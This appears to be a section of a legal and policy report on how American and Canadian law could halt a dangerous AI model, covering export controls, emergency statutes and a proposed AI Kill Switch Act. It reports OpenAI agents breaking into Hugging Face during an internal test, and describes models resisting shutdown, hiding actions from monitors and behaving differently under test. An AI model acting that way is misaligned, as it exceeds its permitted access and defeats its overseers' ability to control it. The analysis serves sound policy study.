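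Whether a government should have to win that argument before it acts is a separate question. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi thinks that there was no real jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down. In his view, the White House needs the power to demand a withdrawal for good reason, and deserves some deference if it asserts an emergency. Export law gave officials roughly that power. They moved quickly because they did not have to publish findings or hear from the company first, and Anthropic objected to the lack of these requirements.

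### What Commerce relied on

The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg obtained and printed the text on 16 June, as the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* records. The provisions that Commerce cited are therefore known, although Perez described the letter's legal basis as unstated as late as October.

Export lawyers call this kind of letter an "is informed" notice. Commerce normally sets export licence requirements through public rules, with time for comments. An "is informed" notice lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence from then on. Commerce had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. In this one, it told Anthropic to apply for a licence through a government website. The notice would stay in force until Commerce revised or withdrew it.

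Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Act mentions imposing these controls by informing a person that they need a licence, so that method was sound. But this part of the Act covers only technology that agencies have identified through a joint process that includes public comment. A challenger would ask whether officials had done that for AI models. A Biden-era rule had put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

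Commerce also cited a regulation on exports that foreign military intelligence services might use. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered the citizens of every country. Commerce did not say in its letter what military intelligence use it had in mind. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access.

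A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export. If Anthropic sent the weights to a customer in France, that would be an export in the ordinary sense. If it gave them to a French engineer in San Francisco, that would be a "deemed export" to France under the regulations, because the engineer would have received controlled technology. But Fable's users receive only answers to their questions, never the weights.

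The Harvard Law Review essay describes calling that exchange a release of technology as "a considerable stretch". Commerce said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access alone. It has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although an engineer can, with patience, reconstruct something like the source code from it.

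Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. This is the government's best argument for treating access as equivalent to release, but the comparison with object code weakens it. If the chance of laborious copying does not make the release of object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

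Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers are themselves exports when they contain information needed to develop something already controlled, such as hacking tools. That theory would support a ban on certain answers better than the letter's ban on the whole model. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet, so it evidently doubted that existing law covered remote use.

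### The emergency alternative

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the nearest true emergency law. It overlapped with export controls from 2001 to 2018, when Presidents used an IEEPA emergency to keep the export rules in force after the older export statute had lapsed. The table compares the two systems as they stand now.

| | Export Control Reform Act | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
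| Trigger | Commerce decides that an item needs a licence; no emergency required | The President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad |
| Reach | Exports, transfers abroad, and releases of technology to foreign nationals in the United States | Transactions and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest |
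| Main exceptions | Published software and technology | Personal messages and informational materials |
| Criminal penalty | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | The same |
| Civil penalty, before inflation adjustments | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction | $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction |
| Challenge in court | Congress excluded the usual law for reviewing agency decisions | The usual law applies to agencies' orders |

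The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the President to proclaim the emergency, name the powers to be used and notify Congress. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. None of this would delay a halt order. Several dozen emergencies are in force at any time, including one from 2015 about cyberattacks from abroad.

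IEEPA's requirement of a foreign element is a much greater obstacle. The statute fits a foreign developer well. The President could forbid American cloud companies to host its models and American customers to pay for them, which would help in scenario C, where the harmful model is hosted abroad or runs from open weights. If the developer is American, its foreign customers and shareholders might give foreigners an "interest" in its property, a term Treasury reads broadly. But the threat would also have to come largely from outside the country, and an American model that goes wrong by itself in Virginia is a domestic threat.

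The Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, leaves room for halt orders under IEEPA, the 1977 law it interpreted. Besides the power to "regulate", IEEPA lets the President "prevent or prohibit" dealings in foreign property, and the Court did not narrow those words. A President can therefore still use IEEPA to ban a foreign product but not to charge a one-dollar tariff on it, a result the dissenters criticized as odd. An order that stopped American companies from hosting a foreign model would rest on the safer power to "prevent or prohibit". The ruling is a bigger obstacle to a general AI licensing system under IEEPA, which would again require finding a large new power in a general word. The Court did not interpret the export statute, but a developer's lawyers would ask a judge to read "release" just as strictly.

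In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads hours before it was due to start, partly because IEEPA exempts informational materials from the President's powers. An AI developer would argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. The exemption may not cover them, because the sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist, and a chatbot writes its answer after the user asks. Published weights do already exist, so open models might have a stronger claim than closed ones.

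The Harvard Law Review essay describes IEEPA as a weaker basis for the June order than export law, which seems right. Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" notice. The order's legal basis was uncertain, but Commerce probably chose the better of two poorly suited options.

### Why the order worked and where it would fail

Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could ask its partners to shut off, so the company could withdraw it worldwide in an evening. Anthropic also had foreign customers and staff, which gave Commerce a legal basis to act. The order formally restricted only foreigners, but it became a halt order because Anthropic's records did not let it distinguish them from Americans.

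Orders like this one may become less able to halt a model as companies prepare for them. An alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey an identical order by cutting off foreigners and leaving the model running for everybody else.

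In scenario B, where a model running in the United States is disrupting essential services, a similar order could help a lot if the cause is a public product with users all over the world. It would do little about a model that is causing damage on its own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test, with no foreign customers using them. Barring foreigners from the model would have left the agents running and might have shut out some of the engineers trying to stop them. Rozenshtein similarly argues that a control on Fable's weights would have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

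Scenario A, the dangerous training run in a domestic data centre, mostly falls outside these laws because training a model is not exporting it. If the staff are all American and nobody outside the company can use the unfinished model, Commerce has no transaction to license. In practice, the large developers employ many foreign researchers. An order barring them from access to the weights would have a firmer legal basis than the June letter did, because the weights are clearly technology. Such an order could slow a run badly, but it would not require the American staff to stop.

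Officials might argue instead that foreign spies want to steal the weights, which would supply the foreign threat that IEEPA requires. That threat is believable and would justify orders to guard the weights or keep them away from particular people, but it is a poor reason to end the training run.

Open weights fall outside Commerce's power for a different reason. The export rules do not cover software that its owner has published for anyone to take, so Commerce loses its power over a model at about the time the developer loses control of the copies. Anthropic could have claimed the same exception for Fable, which it had released widely, though the argument is weaker for a model that people can use but not download. Commerce could send a letter before a developer publishes its weights, if it learns of the plan in time.

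### If a company refuses

Nobody has tested what would happen if a developer ignored such a letter. The penalties are far heavier than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine. A company with a million foreign customers could face civil fines of at least $300 billion if a court counted each customer as a separate violation. A court would be unlikely to impose that sum, but no board would want to take the risk, and executives could face prison. Here too, a developer with a good legal case would probably obey first and sue afterwards.

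Companies normally challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge review whether the agency followed the law and had sensible reasons. The Export Control Reform Act excludes that kind of review. A company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the latter claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. The order may therefore be hard to overturn even if it is legally weak.

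Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The Californian company makes software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It said it would also ask the court to suspend the order while the case went on. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint argues that the order went beyond both the export statute and IEEPA, and that Fable's outputs are informational materials. Anthropic did not join the suit, and said it was grateful to the administration for working towards a solution.

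The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted from a judge. By then, Anthropic had promised officials early access to its most capable models, technical staff to help test them and computing power for the government's own research. A halt order that lasts three weeks may end in a bargain before any court reviews it, and the company has a strong incentive to make one.

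### Free speech

The First Amendment's protection of speech may limit the government's power to withdraw an AI model, because Americans use models to write and to look things up. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people write with it, but not the model's weights.

The argument that model weights are speech draws on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program whose author needed a government licence to publish it. The courts treated source code as speech because programmers read it to understand one another's ideas. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the author meant. But *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and Vagle's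 *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

Even if they are, the government may sometimes restrict them. Mark and Scher distinguish a ban on publishing AI research from a requirement to get approval before releasing a model. Judges presume that a research ban is unconstitutional unless the danger is direct, immediate and irreparable. They more readily accept an approval system with fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court held that such systems must give applicants a quick decision and a prompt hearing before a judge.

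The June letter would do badly on that test. It had no end date, it set no standard that Anthropic could meet, and Congress had restricted judicial review. Vagle argues that any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Commerce could add a deadline and a clear standard to its next letter without a new statute, which would make the order easier to defend.

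The government's simplest reply would be that it restricted only foreigners, that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that Americans lost Fable because of Anthropic's poor records. That explanation is hard to believe because officials demanded in the 1 p.m. phone call that the company take both models down altogether. A judge might conclude that the loss to Americans was the purpose of the order rather than a side effect.

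Courts do not always put free speech above national security, however. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would close TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, although some 170 million Americans used the app. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, not about the content of the videos. The government could make a similar defence of an order based on what a model can do to a hospital's computers. It could not do so if the order followed a quarrel about the model's opinions or punished the developer for criticising the government. A California court saw one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic as that kind of punishment. A developer has an even weaker free-speech claim when the model is still in training, because it has no readers yet.

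### The voluntary framework

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for developers to let the government review advanced models. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models and cites no statute that could support one. Before the letter, Just Security, a law and policy site, predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to make such a scheme compulsory.

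Officials seem to have expected Anthropic to follow the executive order even though compliance was voluntary. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports their complaint that the company had failed to "honor" it. On 26 June, with Fable still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model generally in July, after the administration reportedly approved it. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, describes the government choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases.

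*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the result licensing in practice. Conner's earlier piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step amounted to a licensing regime, but that after the export order every other developer knew what might follow if it refused a request. The centre leans towards the Democrats, but writers elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same charge, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. By October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share them with other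 governments.

"Licensing" describes the companies' incentives accurately but overstates the framework's legal force. Under a real licensing system, releasing a model without approval would be an offence. Here, a developer that ignored the framework would risk another export letter, and it is doubtful whether access to a model counts as an export. That risk was apparently enough for OpenAI, which has foreign customers and runs its models on servers it can switch off. It would matter less to a company that had neither foreign customers nor such servers. The framework also does not cover the hardest case, open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that American developers do not have to submit these models for testing.

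## American disaster and communications law, and the bill offered to fill the gap

The Stafford Act, a 1988 disaster-relief law, is what the President usually uses when a hurricane overwhelms an American state. It covers almost any kind of emergency and can be invoked within hours, but it gives the government very little power over private companies. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close communications facilities, but Congress wrote most of that section for wartime.

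### What a disaster declaration can do

The Stafford Act defines an emergency as any occasion when the President decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health and safety, or avert the threat of a catastrophe. It defines a major disaster, which brings more generous aid, as a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. *The Legal Landscape for Emergency Management in the United States* notes that the words "regardless of cause" allowed presidents to use the Act after terrorist attacks.

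Disabling hospital computers would not be a natural catastrophe, so a model that did this would cause a major disaster only if it also caused something like an explosion at a chemical plant. The attack would easily count as an emergency, however. Scenario A, the dangerous training run, might also count, because the President can declare an emergency to avert a catastrophe that has not happened. The British test for an emergency is harder to meet.

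A state governor or the head of a tribal government normally asks for the declaration and must show that the crisis is too big for the state or tribe to handle. The President can act without a request if the federal government has the main responsibility for the subject. President Clinton did so within hours of the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, and President Trump did so for Covid-19 in March 2020. An attack on the national payment system would probably qualify too.

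After a declaration, the President can direct federal agencies to use their existing powers and resources to help, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays at least 75% of the eligible costs. In scenario B, where a model is disrupting essential services, FEMA could send medical teams and supplies to the affected hospitals and reimburse a county for its emergency workers' overtime. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could send specialists to help restore the computers.

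None of this would stop the model, because a declaration gives agencies more work and the money to do it, but no new authority over a developer or a data centre. If CISA could not order a cloud provider to disconnect a customer before the declaration, it still could not do so afterwards. Homeland Security can already issue emergency directives on computer security, but these bind only federal civilian agencies. A directive could make a federal tax office stop using a model, but it could not make a private hospital do the same.

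Title VI of the Act, which descends from a 1950 civil defence law, comes closer to a power of command. It lets FEMA acquire facilities for emergency preparedness by compulsory purchase and take possession of them immediately. Preparedness includes measures to reduce the effects of man-made events on civilians, so a government lawyer might argue that FEMA could take over a data centre and, as its new owner, switch off the machines. The government would probably try this only in desperation. It would owe the previous owner the market value of the building, which could run to billions of dollars, and a judge would ask whether officials needed the data centre to prepare for an emergency or only wanted to close it.

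### Section 706 and the war requirement

Section 706 appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* under the heading "War powers of President". The President can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", but can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. The wire power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress stops it sooner.

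The difference matters because data centres mostly connect to the outside world by cable. In scenario B, an ordinary national emergency would let the President close the mobile phone masts near the data centre, but not the cables that the model uses. The chips emit faint radio waves, as all electronics do, but that would not let the President shut them down. Apart from radio stations, the President can close only devices that someone could use to navigate from more than five miles away. Congress added that rule in 1951, when it was worried that enemies could navigate by American radio signals.

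Congress included the requirement of war deliberately. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, traces the section's history to the Radio Act of 1912 and the First World War. Congress added the power over wire communications in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to a congressional report on the bill, the President could use this power during a war or threat of war, and only as far as national security and defence required.

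If a foreign state were using an AI model to attack American hospitals, the President could plausibly proclaim a threat of war, and judges would be reluctant to disagree. If an American company's model had gone wrong, there would be no enemy and so no threat of war. The President therefore could not use the wire power in the simplest version of scenario B, or in scenario A unless a hostile government was involved.

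### Is a data centre a communications facility?

Writers on section 706 have mostly asked whether a President could use it to shut down the internet. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary of a bill to restrict the power, says many people interpret section 706 as an "internet killswitch". Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* reports that Jessica Rosenworcel of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, is also worried that a President could do this. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the President's powers sweeping.

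Others are less sure. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls the powers "nebulous". Laura B. West argues that existing law is "wholly inadequate" for isolating or shutting down computers during a massive cyberattack. She also argues that most scholars have been too quick to assume that section 706 would be enough.

The government could reasonably argue that a data centre is a facility for wire communication. The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by cable, including the equipment and services incidental to sending them. A chatbot receives a question by cable and sends its answer back the same way. Courts have also applied the Act to inventions Congress could not have foreseen in 1934. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the Act covered cable television.

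A data centre's owner would reply that the building exists to process information, and that the cables are incidental to that work. The owner could add that section 706 also lets the President suspend the FCC's rules for the same "facilities or stations", which suggests that Congress meant the kind of facility the FCC regulates. The FCC decided in 1980 to leave data processing services largely unregulated, even when customers reach them by telephone line.

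The government's argument is even harder to make for a training run. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data by cable, so on a very literal reading the whole cluster is a communications network. But that reading would also cover any office with two computers connected by a cable, and a judge would hesitate to find that Congress had given the President power to close every office in the country.

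The most sensible reading is probably a middle one, in which the cables and switches that connect a data centre to the outside world count as facilities for wire communication but the computers that train and run models do not. The President could then use section 706 in wartime to cut a model off from the public, but not to stop the computers. That would end the disruption in scenario B but not the training run in scenario A.

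### A blunt remedy

Even after proclaiming a threat of war, a President might not want to use section 706 against a model. The section lets the government close a facility that may serve hundreds of customers, but provides no procedure for disconnecting just one. Closing the links to a large data centre could cut off a hospital's records, a bank's website and a city's emergency dispatch system along with the model. In scenario B, where the model is already harming some hospitals, the closure would harm others.

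It might also fail because large developers run popular models in several data centres at once and can shift traffic between them automatically. The government would have to close all of them or persuade the developer to cooperate, and cooperation would make the order largely unnecessary. Eshoo's office similarly says that nobody can simply shut down the internet as a whole, because it is decentralised.

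Gruetzemacher distinguishes losses of control where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He thinks drastic measures against computing, networks and power would need national-security-level authorisation. Section 706 offers something like that authorisation for networks, but only in a crisis that resembles war. Closing network links might be worth the damage if a model were copying itself across the country and nobody could say which machines it was on, but it would not be worth it for a single misbehaving service.

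The procedure could be quick. Under a standing executive order, the director of the White House science office can exercise the powers once the President issues the proclamation. The government would have to compensate owners if it used or took control of a facility, but the section does not require compensation for closing one.

### What research on readiness found

Researchers studying how the American government would handle an AI emergency have written much more about detecting the danger than about the legal power to stop it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical crises: a model speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of the model, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, and a company publishes the weights of a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons.

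For the first crisis, Wasil and colleagues want the government to stop the model's development within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. They do not say which law would allow this, which matters because in their scenario the company's leaders refuse when its safety staff ask for a pause. They also suggest that the United States would probably nationalise advanced AI development. The steel seizure case shows that a President who tries this without authority from Congress can lose in court.

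Wasil and colleagues identify mostly practical gaps. An employee might notice a dangerous ability that no formal safety test had looked for, and the 2024 reporting rules would not have required the company to tell the government. A junior official who heard of it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why a model that is good at AI research is a threat to national security. The government had no plan for what to do next. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with developers' staff, inspectors inside the companies, a hotline, emergency drills, and written plans that include the phone numbers of the people who can act.

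They come closest to the legal problem when they observe that a company that reported a danger might still not have to act on it, and conclude that the government may need certain "information or authorities in advance of the emergency", such as the ability to shut down a data centre quickly. That conclusion is a suggestion for further research, so it gives little support to the claim that current law falls short. Their point about detection has become stronger since 2024, because President Trump rescinded the reporting rules they discussed.

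RAND's 2025 report on loss of control, by Somani and colleagues, likewise concentrates on recognising and containing an incident. Governments have no common way of deciding which model abilities are warning signs. They rely mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. There is also no agreed threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. RAND's summary recommends that governments consider compulsory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and track compute, but it does not mention a power to order a halt.

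The missing threshold is partly a legal problem, though RAND does not present it as one. A minister or President who invokes an emergency law has to explain why the facts justify it, and an agreed definition of loss of control would make that explanation easier to write and to defend in court.

Staffing is a separate weakness, because even under a perfect statute an official would need someone who could tell whether the developer had switched the model off. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that the federal government has too few specialists in AI security and that hiring them typically takes months. It proposes a reserve corps of outside experts who already have security clearance.

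### A break-in with no known culprit

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that this happened during an internal test "which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew the source. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, Hugging Face reported the breach a week before OpenAI said publicly, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

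On the first day, even a Homeland Security Secretary with full power to halt any AI model in the country would have known who the victim was and had a description of the attack, but would not have known which model to name in the order.

The government could have identified only Hugging Face and the companies whose networks carried the traffic. Closing Hugging Face's connections might have protected it, but would have completed the damage by taking it offline. An order to every large developer to stop all its AI agents would have covered OpenAI, but it would also have shut off tools that thousands of uninvolved businesses were using, and a court could hardly have found that proportionate.

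A power to demand information would have been more useful. Few companies run models capable of such an attack, so officials could have sent each one the details and required an immediate search of its records. OpenAI might have traced the intrusion in hours instead of four days if an official had asked it to look. The Defense Production Act includes a power to obtain information, but using it takes some preparation, so it is not an obvious tool for the first hours of a cyberattack.

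Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion when OpenAI discovered the source, so a halt order could only have prevented a repeat. The incident therefore supports a shutdown power less strongly than the politicians who cited it suggested. It better supports fast reporting between companies and the government. But a less skilled victim might have needed a halt order, and a four-day search for the right company would then have been far too slow.

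### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The government already had a way to stop a model, as its export control letter to Anthropic had shown six weeks earlier, but the legal basis was doubtful.

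The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to take "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident. That could mean suspending particular users, cutting off all access or shutting the system down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred.

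Four kinds of event would count as a covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

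Only the second requires anyone to suffer harm. A model that disabled the software monitoring it could be shut down the same day for that alone, which would be much harder to justify under the British or American emergency laws. The sponsors' summary and some news reports describe the bill too broadly, because even a dangerous system could be shut down only after an incident had happened. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models that the government considers too dangerous.

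The bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would prevent the government from ordering a developer to shut down a model released in June until at least the following January, because the model earned nothing the year before. A court might avoid this by counting the company's revenue from all its large models together. The Secretary could also fix it through the annual rules the bill requires to update its definitions of covered companies and systems.

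A training run like the one in scenario A would fall outside the bill, because the developer does not yet offer the model to anybody. New clause 12, the British proposal, had the same gap. The bill would also do little about open weights, since it covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar.

### The incident that the bill might not cover

Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system or making it misbehave in order to find its flaws. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

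The exclusion for testing may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment is not controlled if the models in it can break into another company. Homeland Security could argue that the test legally ended when the models got out. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bigger obstacle is that the model was unreleased, because the bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others. The Secretary could change that limit by rule, but not the definition of a covered incident.

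The published copy of the bill has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. Its drafters presumably wanted companies to be able to look for dangerous behaviour without fearing that finding it would lead to a shutdown. That aim is sensible, and the exclusion could achieve it just as well if it ended as soon as a test affected anyone outside the company.

The bill's reporting deadline would not have solved the problem of not knowing which company to address, either. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had used all of that time after its four-day search, the government would have learned the source 19 days after the intrusion. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill allows 24 hours for a first report. The American bill's subpoena power is a better tool, because Homeland Security could use it to demand documents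 and testimony from every large developer on the first day.

### Shutdown equipment, fines and appeals

As with new clause 12, the most useful part of the bill may be the duty to prepare. Within 90 days of enactment, Homeland Security would have to require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The department would also have to consider requiring less drastic options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an older version. Neither the Stafford Act nor section 706 requires a company to prepare for a shutdown.

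The bill's penalties are also of a different order from those in the older laws.

| | Stafford Act | Section 706 | AI Kill Switch Act, as drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The President decides that states need federal help | A proclaimed war or threat of war for wire facilities; any proclaimed national emergency for radio | Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred |
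| Power over an AI system | Almost none | Close the communications links | Restrict or shut down the system |
| Maximum penalty for a company | No fixed fine for disobeying an order | $5,000 | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions |
| Maximum penalty for an individual | $5,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation | $1,000 and a year in prison, or $20,000 and 20 years if the person meant to harm the country or help a foreign one | None |

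A company that ignored a shutdown order for 60 days could owe $1.2 billion, or $20 million a day. For a business with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest the bill would cover, that is almost 15 times its daily revenue. But a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, more than the maximum fine. Defying the order would lose it money only if it also counted its costs, the harm to its reputation and the risk of a court injunction, which the government could seek as well as the fine. Section 706 could still worry an executive more, because it can lead to prison.

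Homeland Security could impose the fines only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but the order would take effect without a hearing. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not stop that court from suspending an order, though the court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

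The order would have no expiry date, unlike British emergency regulations. Congress would receive a report but would not vote on the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records. This would keep the evidence for a later court case and let the company restart the model if it won, but would leave a dangerous model in existence.

### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress does not, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They might have a better chance then, because House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth most senior position, on 18 November, and their party is about to control the House.

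The bill's failure could make it slightly harder for a President to rely on the older laws. In the steel seizure case, Justice Black noted that Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize businesses in an emergency. Courts give much less weight to a bill that never reaches a vote. Still, a developer challenging a halt order would point out that members of both parties had thought the government needed clearer authority, and that Congress had not provided it.

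## Canada, Australia and China: emergency law tested in court, tied to infrastructure, and extended to AI

Canada's Emergencies Act is a close counterpart to Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, and judges have examined it in detail. The government has used it once, in February 2022, against protesters who had blocked the centre of Ottawa with trucks. Two courts ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, but their rulings came years after the measures had ended. The case therefore gives less support than it may seem to for the complaint that emergency powers are too easy to challenge.

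### Canada's threshold

Canada's Parliament passed the *Emergencies Act* in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which earlier governments had abused. The new act divides emergencies into four types, each with its own powers.

| Type | What must exist | Power closest to a halt order | Initial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | A real or imminent natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | Requisition property; direct people to provide essential services | 90 days |
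| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada | Prohibit the use of specified property | 30 days |
| International | Intimidation, coercion or serious force involving Canada and another country | Control any specified industry or service, including its equipment | 60 days |
| War | Real or imminent armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | Any order the cabinet reasonably believes necessary or advisable | 120 days |

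Whatever its type, the situation must also be a "national emergency". It must be urgent, critical and temporary. It must either endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale that a province cannot handle, or threaten the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty, security or territory. It must also be a situation that "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada". (Britain's similar test is looser, because ministers there need only show that the other law might not be effective enough.)

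The cabinet must believe on reasonable grounds that such an emergency exists. The original bill would have required only that the cabinet be "of the opinion" that one existed, and the Federal Court inferred from the change that Parliament expected judges to check.

The 2022 litigation was about protesters, so the Act's application to AI has to be inferred from its text. The Act takes its definition of a public order emergency from the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The part the cabinet relied on in 2022 requires serious violence, or a threat of it, in pursuit of a political or ideological objective. A malfunctioning model has no such objective, so unless terrorists or a hostile state were using it, the cabinet would do better to declare a public welfare emergency, which includes an accident that may cause "a breakdown in the flow of essential goods, services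 or resources". That fits scenario B, where a model is disrupting essential services, fairly well. In scenario A, the dangerous training run, ministers could argue that an accident is imminent, but they would face the same dispute over test results as ministers in Britain.

The Act's most useful power is a ban on using specified property, such as a named cluster of chips. This is almost exactly what a halt order needs, but the Act grants the power only for public order emergencies, which are the wrong type. In a public welfare emergency, the cabinet would have to requisition the machines or direct engineers to switch the model off as an "essential service", which stretches the phrase.

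Requisition would probably work, but the government must pay reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers a loss because of emergency measures. A thirty-day halt to a run on 100,000 rented chips could waste about $180 million in rent alone, although the cabinet can cap compensation by regulation. Anyone who disobeys an order faces up to five years in prison, far more than under the British Act, but the maximum fine is only C$5,000.

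### Nine days in February 2022

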